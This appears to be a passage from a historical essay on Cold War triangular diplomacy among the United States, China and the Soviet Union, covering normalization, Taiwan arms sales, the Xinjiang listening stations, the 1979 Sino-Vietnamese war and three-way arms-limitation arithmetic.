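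Briefing the Chinese seems to have limited the damage. On 4 June, after they had seen a nearly finished text, Huang Zhen, head of China's new liaison office in Washington, told Kissinger that Mao would welcome another visit from Nixon. But disclosure is a limited remedy, because each set of documents Kissinger passed to the Chinese was also evidence that he gave away other governments' confidences, and they had no way to check that he was showing them everything.

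Moscow could still use the signed agreement against China. Soviet diplomats approached the British and seemed ready to ask more governments to join. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé warned Kissinger that such an effort, or a United Nations resolution endorsing the agreement, could be designed to isolate Beijing. If dozens of states signed, China would look like the only obstacle to preventing nuclear war.

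The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question* found Soviet comments on the agreement much more joyful than Kissinger's. Western Europeans were unhappy with it. Most NATO governments learned of the text shortly before the signing, and some feared that Washington had weakened its nuclear guarantee. Article VI protected that guarantee in its wording, but the allies had reason to wonder about it, since Washington had discussed its limits for a year with the Soviet Union, the country it was aimed at. Washington did not consult them on the October alert either, and afterwards the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person".

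Britain, which had helped write the agreement, had much less to fear from it. Kissinger also needed the others' trust, and he could probably have told them earlier without losing the negotiation, since Gromyko already knew the British were informed.

### Kissinger's offer to Zhou, November 1973

Kissinger, now also secretary of state, went to Beijing in November and offered China some of the military cooperation that Gromyko had warned against. On the 13th he proposed to Zhou that the United States use its satellites to detect Soviet missile launches and warn Beijing over a link within minutes. He suggested that a public hot-line agreement, like the one between Washington and Moscow, could conceal the arrangement. He also offered help with radar technology, and had said earlier in the visit that the United States could supply equipment if a Sino-Soviet war dragged on.

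Zhou said early warning would be a great help but must not make the two countries look like allies. He promised to study the idea. Kissinger left the next day, and the Chinese government never took up the offer.

The best-documented reason is Mao's suspicion of Zhou. According to Chinese accounts, Zhou tried to consult Mao that night and was told that Mao was asleep. Mao then decided that Zhou had been too accommodating. From late November the Politburo spent days denouncing Zhou and Marshal Ye Jianying for giving in to the Americans. After that, no Chinese official had much reason to revive the subject. Mao also reportedly said that someone wanted to lend China an umbrella and that China did not want it.

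He had a point, whatever his motives. China would have depended on a foreign government to warn it of an attack, and that government could have turned off the link or used it to influence China's actions in a crisis. The military benefit was also small in 1973. A missile fired from Soviet Asia would reach northern China in about 15 minutes, far too soon for crews to prepare China's own missiles. A warning might have given leaders time to reach shelters and some bombers time to take off, but it could not have saved most of the missiles.

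Kissinger judged China's need for American help by its weakness against the Soviet Union, and missed how dangerous it was for a Chinese official to be seen accepting American protection. The United States and China shared intelligence on Soviet missiles only after both Mao and Zhou were dead.

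## Deciding how far to side with one power: the United States and China, 1977–1985

Mao and Zhou died in 1976, and Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. He inherited Nixon's unkept promise to recognise the People's Republic and an unfinished treaty with the Soviet Union, SALT II, which would limit long-range nuclear weapons. Carter wanted to complete both, but his advisers disagreed over how much he should risk one to achieve the other.

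One option was to play the *China card*, which meant using closer ties with China to pressure the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service (1981) wrote that the debate over this option was "somewhat academic" until the United States and China opened diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, because American planners could not seriously consider it before then.

### The case for balance and the case for China

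Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw détente, the easing of Soviet-American tension, as the best hope for a more peaceful world. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on China from 1977 to 1980, he opposed any policy that improved relations with Beijing but harmed détente. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, doubted that détente was solid. He expected a partnership with China to make Soviet leaders feel less secure and so behave better. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sided with Brzezinski because he wanted to prevent a new Sino-Soviet alliance.

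Vance did not oppose *normalization*, the establishment of ordinary diplomatic relations with China, and he proposed the date for announcing it. He warned in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, in late December 1978, that a "tilt" towards either power could dramatically increase world tensions and would weaken Washington's control over how far apart Moscow and Beijing stayed. He wanted to sell more non-strategic goods to the Soviet Union so that American firms could enter the Chinese market without Washington seeming to favour China.

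Brzezinski denied that he wanted to play the China card. In an October 1979 weekly report, published as *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, he told Carter that there were many Chinese cards and that Carter had just dealt one. He compared the Soviet Union to Germany before 1914, which feared encirclement and reacted so clumsily that it drove Britain, France and Russia together. He thought Soviet leaders would restrain themselves only when they saw that assertiveness would hurt Soviet interests.

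Carter's notes suggest that he was closer to Vance at first. He wrote "The most important" beside Vance's sentence about a careful balance, and he ranked relations with Moscow above every other issue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the administration had decided by May 1978 to settle with China first and then negotiate with Moscow from a position of superiority, but that describes Brzezinski's policy better than Carter's.

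### The terms on Taiwan

China set three conditions for diplomatic relations. The United States had to break relations with Taiwan, end the 1954 defence treaty and remove all its forces and installations. A paper that Brzezinski's staff drafted in May 1978 recorded that Washington would accept all three if China met some American concerns about Taiwan's future.

Brzezinski went to Beijing from 20 to 23 May. He spoke to the foreign minister for three and a half hours and, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reviewed the SALT talks in detail. Afterwards Brzezinski told Carter that the Chinese seemed to be offering the United States a choice between continuing to sell arms to Taiwan without a Chinese statement of peaceful intent and stopping the sales in return for one. Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor as party chairman, said that asking for both the sales and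 the statement would lead to two Chinas.

The Americans chose the arms sales, and thought China had tacitly agreed to them. Leonard Woodcock, who headed the American liaison office in Beijing, wrote to Carter that the Chinese accepted the sales as part of "full commercial relations" with Taiwan, although nobody could say so openly. He then negotiated in secret for months. In July Brzezinski urged Carter to put off opening relations with Vietnam, which China regarded as a Soviet client. Carter replied that ties with Vietnam would probably help China and hurt Moscow, but that he did not want to push them yet.

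The tacit agreement nearly failed on the last day. Deng Xiaoping objected strongly when he learned that Washington meant to resume arms sales after a pause. According to China-US Focus, Woodcock told him that such problems would be easier to solve after normalization. Deng went ahead but reserved the right to raise the matter again.

Carter announced the agreement on 15 December 1978. Its main terms were as follows:

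- The United States recognised the People's Republic as China's only legal government and broke official relations with Taiwan.
- It gave the year's notice that the defence treaty required, so the treaty lasted until the end of 1979.
- It promised to withdraw its remaining troops within four months.
- It made no new arms sales commitments to Taiwan in 1979, but kept the right to sell defensive weapons afterwards.
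- It stated its interest in a peaceful settlement. China called reunification its own internal affair.

Many members of Congress objected to the secrecy and to how little the agreement did for Taiwan. *The China Decision and the Future of Taiwan* (1978), published five days after the announcement, made both complaints. The administration answered that it had discussed the main issues with scores of members over two years, but it had not told them that a decision was coming that week.

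Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which the House passed by 339 votes to 50 and the Senate by 85 to 4. Carter signed it on 10 April 1979. The act committed the United States to supply Taiwan with enough defensive arms to protect itself, and called any attempt to settle its future by force a matter of "grave concern". Unlike the old treaty, it did not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan. But it made arms sales, which Beijing had never accepted in writing, part of American law. China protested. Any later president who wanted to trade the sales away would have to deal with Congress.

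### Did normalization delay SALT II?

Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva six days after the China announcement. Carter wrote in his instructions, *Letter From President Carter to Secretary of State Vance*, that he hoped to settle the treaty in principle and invite Brezhnev to the United States from 15 to 19 January. Vance was to repeat Carter's assurance that normalization was not aimed at any other country. Deng was due in Washington on 29 January.

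The first two days went well. The mood changed on 23 December, as Vance reported that day in his *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. Gromyko now wanted to count unarmed cruise missiles under the treaty, which was a completely new position, and he would not compromise on how long a protocol to the treaty should last. Carter wrote on the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

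Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported two explanations from Washington. The first was that Brezhnev was angry about China and did not want Deng's visit to overshadow his own. The second was that Soviet negotiators always raised new points at the last minute, especially when they sensed the Americans were eager. Officials who had favoured normalization tended to prefer the second explanation, while many State Department diplomats preferred the first. Gromyko had carefully avoided making an issue of China, and no available Soviet document settles the matter.

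Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, five months after the date Carter had wanted. Substantive disagreements caused some of the delay, since Vance and the Soviet ambassador were still working on the text in May. Normalization therefore delayed the treaty by five months at most. The delay hurt the treaty, but it is hard to show that it prevented ratification. In January, by the administration's own count as *Time* reported it, 29 senators already opposed the treaty or leaned against it, and 34 could block it.

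At Vienna, Brezhnev spoke about China at length. According to Carter's notes, which he later used in his memoirs, Brezhnev proposed that if a third nation attacked either superpower, the two would respond with "a joint rebuff". Semenov had suggested much the same idea in 1970. Brezhnev also said that he had no objection to normal relations between Washington and Beijing, but that using China's hostility against the Soviet Union would be a serious mistake.

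### Threatening to do more

After normalization, U.S. officials debated military ties with China. In July 1979 Brzezinski proposed telling Moscow to restrain Cuba, whose troops were fighting in Africa with Soviet support. If Moscow did not, he argued, the United States should consider "a limited security arrangement" with China. He thought a full military relationship would be foolhardy because it would damage the chances of lasting détente.

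Brown wanted to visit Beijing. That summer, Vice President Walter Mondale pointed out in his *Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter* that Washington had defence-related talks with Moscow in nine fields and none with Beijing. But he worried about announcing the visit while SALT II was before the Senate. Brown argued in September that the hint of closer military ties with Beijing could make Moscow more careful elsewhere, and that this lever was "one of the few we have".

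In December Vance and Brown set out their disagreement in detail. Vance thought China was most useful to the United States as a powerful Soviet neighbour with which it *might* develop military ties. He thought actually developing them would be more likely to produce "strategic claustrophobia and irrationality" than to moderate Soviet behaviour. He opposed exports for military use and the sale of equipment to move China's nuclear tests underground.

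In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Brown agreed that ambiguity was valuable but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a threat to do more would convince Moscow only if some cooperation with China had already begun, because Soviet leaders could then see how much more Washington could do. He opposed selling China arms for the time being but did not want to rule out sales permanently.

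Neither man resolved a difficulty with this plan. To restrain Moscow, the threat had to be conditional, with the United States limiting its cooperation with China as long as the Soviets behaved well. But American officials also wanted closer ties with China for their own sake, and Brzezinski said repeatedly that these ties did not depend on Soviet conduct. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to think that restraint would gain them anything.

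Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, less than two weeks before Brown arrived in Beijing. On 2 January 1980 Carter decided to seek closer military cooperation with China. Vance and Brown objected. The next day, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records, Carter asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II, and it never voted. Later that month Washington offered to sell China non-lethal military equipment, such as trucks, radios and radar.

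| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A tilt could sharply increase world tension | Vance, December 1978 | Tension rose, but mainly over Afghanistan |
| The prospect of military ties would make Moscow more careful elsewhere | Brown, September 1979 | Moscow invaded Afghanistan with Brown's visit already planned |
| Developing military ties would make Moscow irrational, not moderate | Vance, December 1979 | Moscow did not moderate, and no irrational act is traceable to the ties |

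The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan counts against Brown's forecast more than against Vance's. It does not prove Vance right, because China was probably a minor consideration for Soviet leaders. They were mainly worried about losing control of the communist government in Kabul, and by December 1979 they had less to lose in their relations with Washington because SALT II was already in trouble there.

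The equipment itself made little difference. In September 1980 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, led a delegation around Chinese arms factories. Brzezinski's summary of what a member of his staff saw there said that production methods had not advanced since the Soviet aid of the 1950s. Chinese tanks were so poor that the factories had cut output to 15–20 per cent of capacity, to avoid giving the army vehicles that would only get its own men killed. The technicians thought advanced technology would barely help Chinese forces in the next ten years, and recommended simpler help, such as anti-tank ammunition and better engines.

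### Telemetry and the loss of Iran

The United States and China cooperated most closely on intelligence. A listening station on foreign soil is useful to its owner only while the host allows it, whereas an army can keep using a truck after its supplier turns hostile.

A missile on a test flight radios measurements to the ground, such as its acceleration, its fuel consumption and the moment each stage separates. Engineers need this stream of data, called *telemetry*, because the flight destroys the missile. Anyone else with an antenna in the right place can record it. The Space Review quotes an American analyst of the 1950s who valued one good intercept at five million dollars.

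SALT II made telemetry important for a new reason. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. It counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type. Satellites can photograph a missile but cannot weigh it, while telemetry helps analysts calculate its weight from its acceleration and engine thrust. Neither side allowed inspectors on its territory, so each had to monitor the other's missiles from outside.

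The Soviet Union could defeat this by encrypting the signals. Gromyko agreed to ban encryption that impeded verification, but the two sides disagreed over what the ban covered. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, reports that Soviet negotiators wanted to encrypt data on accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. It also says that the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, while Vance was negotiating in December 1978.

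For years the CIA had recorded Soviet missile tests from northern Iran. Its first site there was at the Shah's hunting palace near the Caspian Sea, according to an earlier history in The Space Review. Early in 1979 the Iranian revolution closed the CIA's two posts. Time's *Spies in the Sky* reported that the posts had helped establish the length, diameter and launch weight of Soviet missiles. Senator Joseph Biden expected verification to decide the Senate's vote on the SALT treaty. The administration was trying to save the treaty and played down the loss. In April, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* reported that it had released data to show that it had tracked an SS-18 to the Pacific coast without the posts. But tracking a missile's flight is easier than determining its weight.

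### The stations in Xinjiang

China offered a replacement. On 20 April 1979, according to a magazine article in the CIA's files, Deng told visiting American senators that he was willing to help fill the gap. Spyscape's *Project Chestnut* says his terms were that the Americans would supply the equipment and train the staff, and China would operate the equipment and share the data.

Most of the rest also comes from journalists. NPR Illinois (2022), drawing on research by the reporter Jane Perlez, says that American transport aircraft brought the equipment to Beijing and that about two dozen technicians from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign signals, trained the Chinese. ThePrint places the stations at Korla and Qitai in Xinjiang. According to Time, American officials admitted in June 1981 that a station there had been running for a year and that Americans now visited only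 occasionally.

Official documents contain much less information. In *CHESTNUT Program in PRC*, a request for the CIA's records, Gutman notes that James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, had publicly acknowledged the stations. Carter's published papers mention a secret project with China in September 1979 whose planning group included Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency. Censors removed the description of the project, so its connection with the stations is an inference. They also cut the details of an offer that Brzezinski repeated to a Chinese diplomat that July. Brzezinski doubted that the Chinese would "come across". If the offer concerned the stations, Deng's conversation with the senators in April had not settled the matter, although later accounts suggest that it had.

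The Chinese stations could only partly replace those in Iran. Telemetry signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the earth's curve hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough. At a distance *d*, that height is roughly *d*² divided by twice the earth's radius of 6,371 km. The better-placed Iranian post was about 1,000 km from the main Soviet test site at Tyuratam and could pick up a missile once it was about 80 km up. Korla is about 1,900 km from Tyuratam, so a missile had to climb to about 280 km. The Americans would therefore have missed more of the early flight, when engine data are most useful for estimating a missile's weight. But Xinjiang was closer than Iran to Sary-Shagan, where the Soviet Union tested missile defences.

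China gained modern equipment, trained operators and a share of the data. According to the magazine article in the CIA's files, the stations also monitored Soviet military communications across the border. This probably mattered more to Beijing than missile data such as the weight of an SS-18. In 1973 Mao had rejected an arrangement that would have made China depend on American warnings, whereas under this one the Americans depended on stations that China ran.

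Both governments kept the stations secret, so the stations could not have served as a warning to Moscow before the story came out in 1981. Any value they had came from the data they collected.

### Arms for the Afghan resistance

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States and China both armed the Afghan guerrillas through Pakistan. China made copies of Soviet rifles, machine guns and rockets, which suited the CIA because nobody could trace them to the United States. Mohammad Yousaf, the Pakistani brigadier who ran the supply line from 1983, wrote in his memoir that until 1984 the CIA bought most of its weapons for the Afghans from China. His account is first-hand, but he was not in a position to know what Washington and Beijing had agreed. The arrangement lasted because it served both countries directly. China was helping to tie down a Soviet army near its western border,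 and was paid for most of the weapons.

### Reagan and the August 1982 communiqué

Ronald Reagan, who defeated Carter in November 1980, had campaigned on restoring official relations with Taiwan but did not do so as president. He inherited a request from Taiwan for a more advanced fighter aircraft. Carter's officials had planned to postpone that decision until after the election, according to the Office of the Historian.

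In June 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, went to Beijing and said that the United States would consider selling China weapons, not only trucks and radar. Chinese leaders did not accept this as compensation for arms sales to Taiwan. They used the right that Deng had reserved in 1978, demanded a date for ending the sales, and threatened to downgrade relations. In January 1982 Reagan refused to sell Taiwan the advanced fighter but let it keep building an older one.

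In a joint communiqué with China on 17 August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan, that the sales would not exceed the quality or quantity of recent years, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. China described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy". The communiqué set no date for ending the sales. Washington then lowered its annual ceiling from about $800 million by about $20 million a year. At that rate, the ceiling would have reached zero after forty years.

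Reagan also weakened the communiqué in private. In July he had assured Taiwan that he would set no end date for arms sales and would not consult Beijing about them. In a memorandum on the day of the communiqué, he made any reduction depend on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. Nixon, by contrast, had privately given Beijing stronger assurances than he gave in public.

In September 1982 Hu Yaobang, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the party's congress that China would never attach itself to any big power. Beijing called this an independent foreign policy and opened talks with Moscow the next month. During Reagan's visit in April 1984, Chinese television cut his criticisms of the Soviet Union from a broadcast of his speech.

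In *The "China Card"*, a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Allen, Feulner and colleagues accused Reagan of making enormous concessions on the assumptions that China was an American ally and would never reconcile with Moscow. Richard Allen had been Reagan's first national security adviser. The study was right that it was unsafe to assume China would never reconcile with Moscow, but its complaint about concessions is less convincing, since Taiwan kept receiving arms.

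Practical cooperation continued despite the quarrel. In 1984 China bought 24 American transport helicopters, and in 1985 Washington approved equipment for making artillery shells, close to what Perry's technicians had recommended five years earlier. According to press reports, the Xinjiang stations were still running in 1989.

### Whether the card worked

Playing the China card mostly failed to change Soviet behaviour. The threat of closer ties between Washington and Beijing did not keep Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, and they stayed for nine years despite the ties that followed. Soviet officials did take the threat seriously. A 1978 Soviet-bloc report in the University of Maryland's digital archive suggests that Washington was holding back from military cooperation with China because it feared a decisive Soviet reaction. If Soviet leaders believed that, they may have seen American caution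 as evidence that their own threats were working.

Siding with China worked better for getting Chinese help than for influencing the Soviet Union. The United States gained a second view of Soviet missile tests and a supplier for the Afghan war. Neither benefit depended on Moscow noticing the cooperation or changing its policy.

The United States also lost its position as pivot around the time it played the China card. By 1980 its relations with Moscow had broken down, more because of Afghanistan than the China card, and the Soviet Union had become the outcast. In Pao's scoring, when an outcast wins over one of the other two powers, both of them gain. China therefore had a reason to keep some distance from Washington, and in March 1982, five months before the communiqué on Taiwan, Brezhnev offered it better relations.

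## Fighting a rival's ally without fighting the rival: China and Vietnam, 1979

On 17 February 1979, less than seven weeks after opening diplomatic relations with the United States, China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union had more than forty divisions near the Chinese border and did not use them. Since at least December, Chinese leaders had been working on how to keep Moscow out of the war, mostly by limiting their attack.

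### A loosely worded treaty

The Soviet Union and Vietnam signed a 25-year treaty on 3 November 1978. If anyone attacked or threatened either country, Article 6 required them to "immediately consult each other" and take "appropriate and effective measures" to safeguard peace and their security ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty of Friendship and Cooperation between the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam*, 1978). Unlike the Sino-Soviet treaty of 1950, which promised military help, this one did not mention troops or weapons, so Moscow could respond with anything from a protest note to an invasion.

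In late December Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and by mid-January it held most of the country. It overthrew Pol Pot's government, a Chinese ally that had killed well over a million Cambodians. Chinese leaders assumed that Moscow was behind the invasion. Zhang (2010), in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam*, notes that Western scholars have found no evidence of this.

China was planning to attack before Vietnam moved. By the Chinese count, clashes on the Sino-Vietnamese border had risen from 752 in 1977 to 1,100 in 1978, and Vietnam was driving out its ethnic Chinese residents. The plan grew over four months and then shrank a little, as Zhang reconstructs it from Chinese officers' memoirs:

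| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| September 1978 | Destroy one Vietnamese regiment in a border county |
| 23 November | Destroy one or two divisions in three to five days |
| 31 December | Destroy three to five divisions, take 15 to 20 days longer, and send two armies through Laos |
| Late January 1979 | Drop the attack through Laos and concentrate on the towns of Lang Son and Cao Bang |

### Planning for a Soviet attack

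On 7 December, when China's Central Military Commission decided on a limited war, some at the meeting feared having to fight on two fronts. The General Staff thought Moscow had three ways to respond. It could invade in strength and attack Beijing, arm ethnic minority exiles to raid Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, or start skirmishes along the border. The staff counted 54 Soviet divisions, ten more than a Western press report gave that year, but judged two-thirds of them short of men and equipment. To invade, Moscow would have to bring troops from Europe and worry about what the Americans would do there.

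The Politburo then decided that the army would halt and withdraw once it had taken Lang Son and Cao Bang, whatever else it had achieved. Deng Xiaoping was open about these limits. Two days into the war, he told the head of the Organization of American States that the fighting would stay in the border region and end once China had made its point (Wilson Center, *Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping Discusses the Vietnam Issue with a Foreign Guest*, 1979). China also massed some 700 jet fighters near Vietnam but kept them out of the battle.

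In the north, China prepared for a Soviet attack in case its limits on the war failed to prevent one. It raised its troops' readiness and ordered them to hold firm if Soviet forces invaded. According to the State Department's *Record of a National Security Council Meeting*, it also moved dependents out of some cities in Xinjiang and put air defences in the north-east on alert.

Foreign observers suspected that China also waited, as a precaution, for the ice on the border rivers to become too weak for Soviet troops to cross. That is doubtful, because in 1969 the ice was still firm enough on 2 March for Chinese guards to walk across it to Zhenbao. Zhang gives a simpler reason for the date. The army was supposed to be ready by 10 January, but a general who inspected it was appalled and asked for another month.

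Moscow could not be sure that China would keep to its limits. On 19 February American officials learned that the Chinese were telling party cadres to expect a struggle that might be long.

### What Deng told Carter

During his visit to Washington, Deng surprised his hosts by asking for a private meeting on Vietnam. On 29 January he told President Carter that China had to teach Vietnam a limited lesson. He went through the possible Soviet responses, said China would hold out if the worst happened, and asked only for moral support.

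The next morning Carter read Deng a handwritten note calling the plan a "serious mistake", as quoted in ChinaFile's *'We're Very Sexy People'*. Carter argued that a short punitive war would not get Vietnam out of Cambodia and might drag China into a quagmire. According to Zhang, the note contained warnings about the consequences but no threat. Deng replied that the operation would be short.

The Chinese ambassador later delivered formal notice. Deng (1979), in *Oral Message From Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping to President Carter*, promised an operation "restricted and limited in scope" and said that China wanted "a tranquil border". Some American records date the message to 15 February and others to 16 February, so Carter had at most two days' warning. The message can hardly have surprised him, because on 14 February the CIA's *Alert Memorandum* (1979) had put the chance of an attack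 at about 60 per cent.

Carter told the National Security Council on the 16th that he felt more sympathy for the Chinese. He wanted to keep their notice secret, and rather regretted receiving it. The council spent most of the meeting drafting a message to Brezhnev. The first draft offered American restraint in return for Soviet restraint, but officials removed the offer to keep their options open. Brzezinski also had the message say that the United States "objected to" China's action rather than "opposed" it, because "oppose" sounded more active in Russian and might encourage Moscow to oppose it too.

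The United States publicly called for both China and Vietnam to withdraw. *Message From President Carter to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* made the same call and added that Vietnam shared responsibility for the situation. According to the State Department record, Carter assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later that month that "we have had no private information on Vietnam", which was untrue.

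Carter may have given Deng information as well as received it. In March Deng told his party's Central Committee that the Americans had criticised China officially but spoken differently in private. He said they had also passed on intelligence that none of the 54 Soviet divisions was at full strength. Deng had a motive to exaggerate American support, since he was defending a war with heavy losses to his colleagues. But his claim is plausible, because Kissinger had given the Chinese similar information in 1972.

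"Acquiescence" describes Carter's response better than "consent". He had told Deng in person not to attack, and Deng had not made the war depend on his approval, but Carter was unwilling to give up anything to stop it. On 19 February, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Vance wanted to delay a trip to Beijing by the treasury secretary, Michael Blumenthal, because going while Chinese troops were in Vietnam might look like support. Carter wrote in the margin that Blumenthal should go as scheduled. Kelly (2024), in *Logics of War in the Era of Reform and Opening*, argues that such ambivalence made the United States appear to condone the war.

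### The fighting

Estimates of the Chinese force vary widely, partly because they count different things. American intelligence reported 170,000 men in 14 divisions near the border just before the attack. Kelly writes that about 200,000 attacked 26 places, and Time's *A Nervous China Invades Vietnam* reports that nearly 250,000 entered the country. In *How China Wins* (2016), Gin, an American army officer, counts nearly 450,000 mobilised.

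Vietnam met the Chinese forces with border units and militia, and kept its five best divisions around Hanoi. The Chinese advanced about 10 km in the first two days, then fought their way into Cao Bang, Lao Cai and Lang Son, which is some 130 km from Hanoi. On 5 March, the seventeenth day, China announced that it was withdrawing. Its last troops had left by 16 March.

Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. *Time* cites a Chinese estimate of some 20,000 soldiers and civilians killed on both sides. A retired Chinese officer told Gin that about 32,000 Chinese soldiers had died, more than that estimate's total for both countries. Vietnam claimed to have killed or wounded 62,500 Chinese.

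### What Moscow did and did not do

On 18 February the Soviet government publicly told China to stop before it was too late and said it would honour its treaty with Vietnam. It also said the Vietnamese could stand up for themselves, which suggested that it did not expect to fight for them. Brezhnev wrote to Carter the same day. In the letter, which appears in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, he asked whether it was "a simple coincidence" that China had attacked so soon after Deng's visit to Washington. He rejected Carter's call for restraint, saying it should go to the aggressor, and warned that the Soviet Union "cannot remain indifferent".

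Moscow sent long-range bombers over the South China Sea and several warships south, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1979 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), which summarises the US Pacific Command's history for that year. Later Russian accounts add that Soviet transport aircraft flew Vietnamese troops north from Cambodia, senior Soviet officers advised the command in Hanoi, and Soviet ships and aircraft collected intelligence for it. They also describe large Soviet exercises along the Chinese border and in Mongolia from 12 to 26 March. These exercises began a week after China announced its withdrawal, so they cannot have caused it.

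The Soviet Union did not attack China or send combat units to fight in Vietnam. A Sino-Soviet war was most likely to start with an accident at sea. Intelligence officers at the US Pacific Command warned that Chinese and Soviet ships could repeat the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when a confused naval encounter off Vietnam helped bring the United States into the war there.

### Why Moscow held back

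One explanation is that China's forces deterred a Soviet attack. By 1979 Moscow had believed for about five years that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and China's army in the north was on alert. The General Staff's estimate supports a weaker version, in which the Soviet divisions held back because they were not ready for a large invasion, rather than because they feared China's response.

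Moscow may also have held back because it did not know what Washington would do. Brezhnev clearly suspected that Deng had American backing. He also wanted to finish the SALT II treaty, and an attack on China would probably have ended the talks. But Carter wrote to Brezhnev to dispel his suspicion. If fear of American involvement was holding Moscow back, that message should have made an attack more tempting, yet no attack came. Brezhnev may not have believed Carter.

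The third explanation is that the war was too small and too short to require a larger Soviet response. Vietnam's main army never had to fight, and Hanoi was never in immediate danger. Short wars also favour the side that has already mobilised. Moscow would have needed weeks to fill its divisions with reservists, but China announced its withdrawal after 17 days.

This last explanation fits Soviet conduct best, because Moscow gave Vietnam about as much help as it needed to survive. The war's small scale seems to have mattered more than its brevity, since China and Vietnam went on fighting along the border for most of the 1980s and Moscow still did not attack China.

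But a limited war would also have justified a limited response. The Soviet Union could have started border skirmishes or raids into Xinjiang, as the Chinese staff had feared, without bringing a single division up to full strength. It did neither, so even small retaliation must have looked unwise. It is reasonable to guess that Soviet leaders feared China would hit back and that relations with Washington would suffer.

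The three explanations are compatible. The less Vietnam was in danger, the less it took to keep Moscow out. To separate them, historians would need records of what Soviet leaders said to one another between 17 February and 5 March:

| Explanation | What the records would have to show |
|---|---|
| China's forces | Leaders rejected an attack because of the losses or retaliation they expected from China |
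| Uncertainty about Washington | Leaders rejected it because of what the United States might do, or because of SALT |
| A limited war | Leaders agreed on a line, such as an advance on Hanoi, beyond which they would act |

Vietnamese records of the Article 6 consultations would also help, because Moscow's restraint is much easier to explain if Hanoi never asked for a Soviet attack on China.

### Gains and losses

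China did not force Vietnam out of Cambodia, where Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989. Its leaders had not really expected to. By January, when they dropped the planned attack through Laos, they had concluded that fighting in the north would have little effect on Vietnamese operations in the south. The war also failed to bring the tranquil border that Deng had told Carter was his aim.

The war showed that a treaty with Moscow would not keep Chinese troops out of Vietnam. Kelly quotes a boast from an internal Chinese propaganda report that the war had destroyed the prestige of the "polar bear". The fighting also exposed how badly the Chinese army needed reform. Deng had the authority to begin it, and he felt entitled to more American technology. When Harold Brown visited in January 1980, the Chinese asked, among other things, to send students to American nuclear weapons laboratories. Brown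 turned down the more ambitious requests.

Vietnam kept Cambodia, but the war devastated its border provinces and left it more dependent on the Soviet Union. Moscow lost some credibility as a protector but gained the use of Cam Ranh Bay, a deep harbour the Americans had developed during their war in Vietnam. The published treaty contained no mention of bases, and the Chinese attack gave Hanoi a reason to allow one. Soviet warships arrived within weeks. By the mid-1980s Cam Ranh was the largest Soviet naval base outside the Warsaw Pact, about 1,200 km across the sea from the American base at Subic Bay.

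Carter's advisers had anticipated the possibility of a Soviet base at Cam Ranh Bay. On 19 February they considered warning Moscow that such a base could make the United States reconsider its refusal to enter a security relationship with China, but they left the question for a later meeting.

At the same meeting, two days after the war had started, they began planning for a Soviet attack on China. In *Memorandum From Michel Oksenberg of the National Security Council Staff*, Oksenberg (1979) had told Brzezinski that even a minor Sino-Soviet clash would show Chinese leaders that their opening to the United States had "bought them little security".

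## Limiting weapons between two powers when others have them

China decided on its own to keep its war with Vietnam small, but rival governments have to agree on numbers to limit weapons, and three governments may not find numbers they can all accept.

### The parity calculation

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the sizes of three forces, and suppose that each government insists on at least as many weapons as the other two have together:

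- *a* ≥ *b* + *c*
- *b* ≥ *a* + *c*
- *c* ≥ *a* + *b*

Adding the three lines gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*). A total can be at least twice itself only if it is zero, so all three governments would have to disarm completely.

Two such governments are enough to prevent an agreement. Adding the first two lines gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so if Washington and Moscow had each insisted on matching the other plus China, they could not have signed any agreement while China had even one warhead. How much this matters depends on the size of *c*, because whenever one superpower reaches its target, the other falls short of its own by 2*c*. In 1969 that shortfall was about 100 warheads, trivial beside the 27,552 American ones. With China's current 620 warheads, it is 1,240, more than a quarter of Russia's military stockpile.

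Governments can instead measure their needs by the damage they must be able to inflict. In September 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States needed to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on any "combination of aggressors", even after a surprise attack. In the same speech, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he estimated that 400 weapons would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. On this measure, a second enemy adds targets, but the United States need not match each of its warheads. If China had added a hypothetical 100 targets, 500 surviving weapons would have been enough, and the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200.

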